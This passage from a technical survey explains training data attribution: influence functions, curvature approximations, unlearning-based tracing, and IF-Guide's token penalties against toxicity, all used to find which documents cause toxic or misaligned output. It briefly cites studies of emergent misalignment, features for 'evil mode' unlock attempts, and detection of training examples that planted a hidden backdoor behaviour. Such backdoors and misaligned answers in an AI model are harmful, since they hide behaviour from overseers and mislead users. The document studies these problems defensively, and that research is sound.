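The researchers then fine-tuned the models on each feature's top 1,000 documents. This made the feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but the human-written text didn't reliably make the models misaligned. For three features, they also had a language model write questions and answers inspired by the top documents. Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time after training on these, compared with 4.0% after training on questions and answers inspired by random documents. The subject matter therefore had some effect, but only when presented as model-written questions and answers.

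### A stand-in corpus

The companies behind these four assistants haven't published their training data, so Vetter and colleagues searched Dolma 3 as a stand-in. Aerni and colleagues did the same with a 10-terabyte snapshot of the web. Exact matching against a stand-in usually underestimates how much of the output appears in the real training data, which includes pages the stand-in lacks. Searching a stand-in for features can at best identify a kind of document. Large web corpora overlap enough that villain stories were surely in all four models' training data, but any particular story may not have been.

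Even in a search of the real corpus, a feature's strong activity on a document shows that the model recognises the content, but is weak evidence that the model learned it from that document. A feature that responds to villain stories will respond to any villain story, including one written after the model was trained. Ranking pages from after the training cutoff alongside older ones, as Cooper and colleagues did with Wikipedia, would demonstrate this if the new pages scored just as high.

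Some of the features may not come from pretraining. The steering test shows that they existed before the fine-tuning on harmful advice, but all four models had already been trained as assistants. A feature for attempts to unlock an "evil" mode could easily have formed during safety training, which often includes such attempts. Checking whether the same feature is active in the base model would help determine whether it came from pretraining or later training.

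Vetter and colleagues say the direct test would be to add or remove such documents during pretraining, which they couldn't afford. A partial test may be possible with the models that Tice and colleagues released, since one of them was trained on a corpus without most text about AI. If features for sinister machines come from that text, they should be weaker or missing in that model. Methods based on gradients, the adjustments that each document makes to a model during training, are meant to estimate the effects of adding or removing documents without retraining.

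## Estimating the influence of single documents

Searches for matching words or features find documents that resemble an output. Influence functions estimate a document's causal effect on the output, meaning how much the output's probability would change if the document had counted for more or less in training. Retraining without the document would measure its effect directly, but doing so for each of a billion documents would take a billion training runs. Influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model instead.

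### The influence formula

A gradient is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters. Each number is the rate at which some quantity changes as that parameter increases. If *f* is the log-probability of the output and *L(z)* is the model's loss on document *z*, the influence of the document on the output is

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here ∇*f* is the output's gradient, ∇*L(z)* is the document's loss gradient, and *H* is the Hessian, or curvature matrix, which describes how the slope of the average training loss changes as the parameters change. High curvature means that the corpus as a whole tightly constrains a parameter, because even a small change to it raises the loss a lot.

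In theory, training ends at a minimum of the average loss, where the gradient is zero. Giving document *z* a small extra weight ε adds ε∇*L(z)* to the gradient. The minimum then moves by −ε*H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*L(z)*, where *H* is the Hessian, or curvature, of the average loss. This shift changes the gradient by just enough to cancel the added term. Its dot product with ∇*f* gives the change in *f*, the output's log-probability.

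Suppose a model has two parameters. The output's gradient is (1, 2), the document's loss gradient is (−2, 1), and the curvature matrix has 2 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Training on the document lowers its loss by pushing the parameters in the direction (2, −1). Dividing by the curvatures gives a shift of (1, −0.25), and the influence is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−0.25) = +0.5. The influence is positive, so more weight on the document would make the output more likely. Without the curvature, the same calculation gives 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, and the document would seem to have no effect.

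The 0.5 is a rate of change. In a corpus of a million documents, each has a weight of one millionth, so deleting this one would lower the output's probability by about one part in two million.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Language models rarely meet that condition. Adding a constant to the curvature makes the calculation work, but the result then describes how the trained model would respond to a change in the document's weight, which is not quite the same as the effect of retraining without the document. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, partly defend the formula by proving that, under certain assumptions, it approximates the result of following a document's effect through every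 step of a long training run, even if the loss has no single minimum.

### Making the calculation affordable

A model with a billion parameters has a curvature matrix with 10<sup>18</sup> entries, too many to store or invert. K-FAC, a common approximation, treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have two million in total. EK-FAC refines K-FAC with another pass over the data to correct the estimated curvatures.

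Computing the document gradients also takes a lot of computer time. *IF-GUIDE* reports that scoring a billion tokens with EK-FAC and a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 145 hours on one high-end processor. At that speed, the six trillion tokens of OLMo 3's corpus that Barmina and colleagues indexed would take about 99 years. Lower numerical precision, batching and a smaller stand-in model cut the 145 hours to 7.5, but those six trillion tokens would still take about five years on one processor.

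Gradient similarity takes less compute because it leaves out the curvature. It counts a document as influential if its gradient points in the same direction as the output's, so it would miss the document in the two-parameter example. TrackStar, a method from Google researchers, compresses the gradients and keeps a rough estimate of the curvature. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains a small text encoder to reproduce the rankings that gradients give. The encoder scores training examples 35 times faster than computing gradients on the target model, and it was competitive with gradient methods at filtering toxic data.

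### Tracing by unlearning

Another approach is to make the finished model forget some data and see what else changes. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, did this for whole datasets. Their method, UnTrac, reverses the usual training step to make the model worse at predicting one dataset, then measures how much the model's loss on a test set changes. In a variant, UnTrac-Inv, the model unlearns the test set instead, and the training dataset whose loss changes most counts as the most influential. UnTrac-Inv needs only one round of unlearning, however many datasets there are.

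They tested both methods on a model with 125 million parameters and eight training datasets. For comparison, they retrained the model without each dataset in turn and measured the change in its loss on toxic statements from ToxiGen. With datasets of equal size, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.42 for UnTrac and 0.37 for UnTrac-Inv. The correlations for gradient similarity and influence functions were between −0.12 and 0.21.

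A correlation of 0.42 is modest, and Isonuma and Titov chose their settings using ToxiGen, which may have inflated it. They also show that a single step of unlearning is roughly equivalent to gradient similarity or an influence function, depending on how the step is taken. Both their methods did poorly with one step, which may explain why the older methods also did poorly.

In the retraining results, a collection of web pages and a collection of books had the most influence on toxic text. That fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that removing books from the Pile made models less toxic.

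In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trace a single generated text to individual training passages. They make two copies of the model, train one to make the text more likely and the other to make it less likely, and rank passages by how much the loss on each passage differs between the copies. To check the ranking, they train the original model for one step on the top passages and measure the change in the text's probability.

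For a model trained on Wikipedia, the change was 134% of the original probability with the top passage alone and 77% with the top 20. For a model trained on old books, the change was 98% with the top passage and 471% with the top 20. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that influence on style usually comes from many passages. An abusive tone is probably more like a style than a fact, so it may also come from many passages.

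### Suppressing tokens that promote toxicity

*IF-GUIDE* used influence functions to find toxic training text and reduce its effect. It first tested the obvious method of removing the most influential documents and retraining, using a 160-million-parameter Pythia model trained on a billion tokens of OpenWebText. To target toxicity in general rather than one sentence, it averaged the gradients of many toxic continuations from RealToxicityPrompts and ranked documents by their influence on that average. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%.

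One problem was that influential documents often owed their scores to commas and words like "the", which occur in toxic and harmless text alike. The researchers therefore subtracted the average gradient of non-toxic continuations. They also scored each token separately, since a long document may have only one toxic sentence:

$$S_{ij} = (\bar g_{\text{toxic}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x_{ij})$$

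Here *x<sub>ij</sub>* is token *j* of document *i*, and each *ḡ* is an average gradient. The paper leaves out the minus sign here and treats high scores as indicating toxicity.

Tokens in the top 1% of scores count as toxic. Because isolated high scores are often spurious, the method starts with documents that have many such tokens and high total scores. It selects the toxic tokens and their immediate neighbours until it has 2% of the corpus. The model still reads these tokens during training, but the loss now penalises it for predicting them:

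$$L = -\sum_{\text{other tokens}} \log p + \sum_{\text{selected tokens}} \log p$$

The researchers trained three Pythia models and a Llama model this way. The models had 160 million to one billion parameters, and each was trained on four passes through a billion tokens. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among 25 samples fell by a factor of 7 to 10. The table gives the results for the largest Pythia model they trained from scratch. Reward-augmented decoding leaves the model unchanged and uses a second model to steer the first model's choice of words.

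| Method, one-billion-parameter Pythia | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 33.5% | 18.7 |
| Word-list filter | 63.7% | 26.0% | 18.5 |
| Toxicity classifier filter | 51.3% | 20.1% | 18.6 |
| DPO | 69.2% | 17.4% | 19.1 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 25.4% | 2.2% | not given |
| IF-Guide | 10.1% | 2.9% | 22.2 |

If all non-toxic prompts carried the same risk, about 1.6% of the ordinary model's continuations would be toxic, compared with 0.9% after classifier filtering and 0.12% with IF-Guide. IF-Guide also raised perplexity by 19%. The researchers suspect that perplexity rose more in larger models because they had too little training data. Applying the same penalty while training finished models further avoided most of this increase. After up to 800 million more tokens, toxic output fell by a factor of 4 to 8, and perplexity rose by at most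 0.5%. This test included a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Tokens selected using the smallest model worked nearly as well for the others.

The factor of 7 to 10 depends partly on the classifier. Detoxify was used both to select the toxic examples that guided the method and to score the output. With a different classifier, trained to detect implied insults and stereotypes, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 56% to 23%, a factor of 2.4. IF-Guide still clearly outperformed ordinary classifier filtering, which reduced the share to 41%, but by a smaller margin than with Detoxify.

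Filtering deletes whole documents, while IF-Guide penalises selected tokens, so IF-Guide's advantage may come from the penalty as much as from the influence scores. Penalising tokens picked by an ordinary classifier would separate the two effects. The penalty also doesn't show that the tokens IF-Guide selected caused the original toxicity, because teaching a model to avoid tokens is different from never training on them. Deleting influential documents tested this directly and had only a small effect.

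### Retraining as a check

Counterfactual retraining is the standard check on an influence score. Researchers remove the highest-scoring documents, retrain the model, and compare the result with what happens when they remove other documents. But *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that the true effect of removing an example varies with the initial weights and the order of the data, so even retraining doesn't give a single right answer.

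Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the effect of removing a document as a change in the whole distribution of models that training could produce. In their small example, removing one data point moved the average prediction most, while removing another barely moved the average but made predictions vary much more between runs. Removing a document could similarly leave the average rate of abusive output unchanged but make that rate vary more from one training run to the next.

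*MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes a document's average effect on newly trained models, across the random choices made in training, from its effect on one particular model. Explaining why a model wrote a given text requires knowing the effect on that particular model. Researchers who measure this effect by retraining have to repeat the original run with the same random choices.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 15 points of English grammar. One test checks whether a model prefers "themselves" to "itself" after a plural subject with other nouns in between. For each point of grammar, they set aside the sentences that showed it directly and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the models with the same initial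 weights and data order.

Removing the evidence for a point of grammar lowered accuracy on that point more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency did. This held for all 15 points of grammar and all five models, with a median extra drop of about 12 percentage points. Accuracy on other points of grammar fell by a median of only 0.3 percentage points. The full check required training 270 models, about a hundredth the size of OLMo 3's smaller version, and took about 5,700 hours of processor time.

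Direct examples made up a median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences. For the five points with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples did less damage than removing the influential sentences that weren't direct examples. If abuse works similarly, many of the documents that lead a model to write it may not be abusive, and a toxicity filter would leave them in the corpus. This would fit the theory that models can learn contempt from fiction and court reports, but grammar is very different from abuse. The experiment also tested large groups of sentences, so it doesn't show that any single sentence's score was accurate.

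Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the training sentences that influence methods rank highest contain the grammatical pattern or fact being tested. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain pattern or fact. They kept only test items that the model trained on all the sentences got right and the other model got wrong, which ties the knowledge to the removed sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but didn't always contain the pattern or fact, and the results varied with the subject, model size and influence method.

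### Errors and disagreements

Some methods estimate a document's influence by following its effect through the recorded steps of training instead of using only the final model. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared such estimates with exact reruns that left one example out of one training step. They found that the largest correctable error came from formulas that assume plain gradient descent. Developers nearly always train language models with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter and carries momentum from earlier steps. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation with the reruns from 0.43 to 0.83 for GPT-2 at one learning rate.

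Most of the remaining error came from treating each parameter's response as linear. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps that followed the example. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the corrected method reached a correlation of 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest. Pretraining uses many steps and fairly high learning rates, so estimates for documents from early in pretraining are probably among the least reliable.

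Different methods also rank documents differently. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, internal activity, text embeddings or shared words, and rankings from these different families had little in common. Even gradient similarity and influence functions had an average correlation near zero, although a simple classifier could often use one method to predict which of two documents the other method would rank higher.

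Those two results are compatible because the classifier was fitted separately for each output and could only keep or reverse a ranking. The two methods must therefore agree on some outputs and give nearly opposite rankings on others. A researcher who looked at only one output could conclude either that the methods agree or that they conflict.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, studied why attribution methods fail by fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. When one document taught a fact, the TRAK method found that document about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught it, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. Ordinary keyword search did well throughout because the invented facts had distinctive names.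 Web text often repeats the same content in different words, and abuse has no distinctive names to search for.

Yu and colleagues improved influence estimates with two changes. They replaced the usual loss with the negative log-odds, and they scored each document by its ten most influential tokens. Under the usual loss, a token that the model predicts with 99% probability contributes only a hundredth as much gradient as it does under the new one, even if it states the fact in question. In one test, the share of the right documents that simple gradient similarity found rose from 1% to 100%. In a retraining check on an existing benchmark, removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered factual accuracy by 40% with the new loss, compared with 8% with the usual one.

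Influence estimates also depend on what is measured about the output. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) used gradient similarity to look for training examples that had planted a hidden behaviour in a Llama assistant. Measuring the loss on the whole response gave a standard detection score of 0.095, no better than the 0.105 from random ranking. Measuring the model's preference between the possible answers raised the score to 0.296.

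### Why drift is a hard target

Suppose a base model, given only the start marker, writes a threat to a neighbour about a fence. Influence scores would show which documents made that exact text more likely. Many might be about fences or neighbours, or might have the same sentence structure. With another random draw, the same model might have written a threat to a referee, and football pages would score higher. Neither ranking would explain why the model writes threats at all.

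A document's influence on one text is also weak evidence of its effect on how often a behaviour occurs. A document could double the probability of the fence threat from one in 10<sup>30</sup> to two in 10<sup>30</sup> and leave the overall rate of threats unchanged. It could even lower the rate by making other threats less likely.

The causes may also be spread over a huge number of documents. At the rate Mendu and colleagues found, C4 has more than seven million toxic documents. If each contributed equally to a model's abusive output, removing one would reduce that output by about a seven-millionth, which no retraining experiment could detect. Adding up the documents' influence scores wouldn't solve this, because the sum may not predict the effect of removing many similar documents together.

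### Attributing a rate

A better target is the rate itself. Let *c(x)* be 1 if text *x* is abusive and 0 if it isn't. The rate of abuse in unprompted samples is

$$R = \sum_x c(x)\, p(x)$$

A single text either is or isn't abusive, but *R* changes smoothly as the model's parameters change, so it has a gradient:

$$\nabla R = R(1-R)\left(\bar g_{\text{abusive}} - \bar g_{\text{harmless}}\right)$$

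Each *ḡ* is the average gradient of log *p(x)* over that kind of sample from the model. Replacing ∇*f* with ∇*R* in the influence formula estimates how a document's weight affects the share of abusive samples. Effects that the document has equally on both kinds of text, such as making commas more likely, cancel out. The same method works for loops or changes of subject if a classifier can recognise them.

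*IF-GUIDE* uses the same difference of averages but takes its examples from web text, so it only approximates the gradient of the model's own toxicity rate. The researchers first tried the model's own completions but found toxic ones too rare and too similar to one another. More sampling could help with the rarity. At the 0.7% rate of Welbl and colleagues' unfiltered model, collecting 1,000 toxic passages would take about 143,000 samples, which is feasible when each is only 20 tokens long.

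The next step would be to group documents by kind, such as comment threads or film subtitles, and retrain several times without the group that seems most influential. Detecting a drop in a rate from 0.7% to 0.63% would take more than 200,000 passages from each model, even before allowing for differences between training runs. No published study seems to have run this experiment on a base model's unprompted output.

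Researchers have tried related methods in fine-tuning, with mixed results. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence on any behaviour that has a smooth measure, such as total loss over a test set. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an average over 300 questions to find examples that affected whether four models would decline to answer an unanswerable question. Deleting the most influential 2.5% of examples, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in those examples changed behaviour much more than rewriting random ones. The scores were therefore useful for choosing examples to edit, but they did not predict the effect of reweighting those examples, which the formula is supposed to estimate.

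*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) had more success with emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on high-influence examples gave misaligned answers more often, and those fine-tuned on low-influence examples did so less often. Selecting examples by how wrong and assertive they were worked less well than selecting them by influence. But the most influential examples differed between models, and the researchers could not convincingly explain what made them influential. Influence scores could help someone change how often a model gives misaligned answers without explaining what in the data causes them.

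### What attribution is for

In the position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (November 2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the main purpose of attribution is explanation. A ranking of documents is useful only for the training run that produced it. But if researchers can work out what the influential documents have in common, they can test that property on other corpora and use it to choose data for later models.

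A document's past contribution to a model is distinct from its future value. A document that helped a model learn something may be useless afterwards, while one the model learned nothing from early on may become useful once the model has learned more. A high influence score is therefore not a reason to add similar documents to the next phase of training.

The paper also separates five questions that each need their own evidence: which data contributed, what property might explain it, whether that property predicts new results, whether changing the data helps, and how the data shape the model's internal computation. IF-Guide, the paper's main example, provides good evidence that changing the training reduces toxicity. This doesn't confirm the explanation for the reduction, and the researchers tested the selected tokens only on the corpus they came from.

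Matlin and colleagues report no new experiments, but they say they would be proved wrong if rules derived from attribution did worse than selection by perplexity or by an ordinary classifier. The comparison would have to use new corpora and give each method the same total computation, including the computation used to find the rules. IF-Guide hasn't been compared in this way with a token classifier that needs little computation, like Rathi and Radford's.
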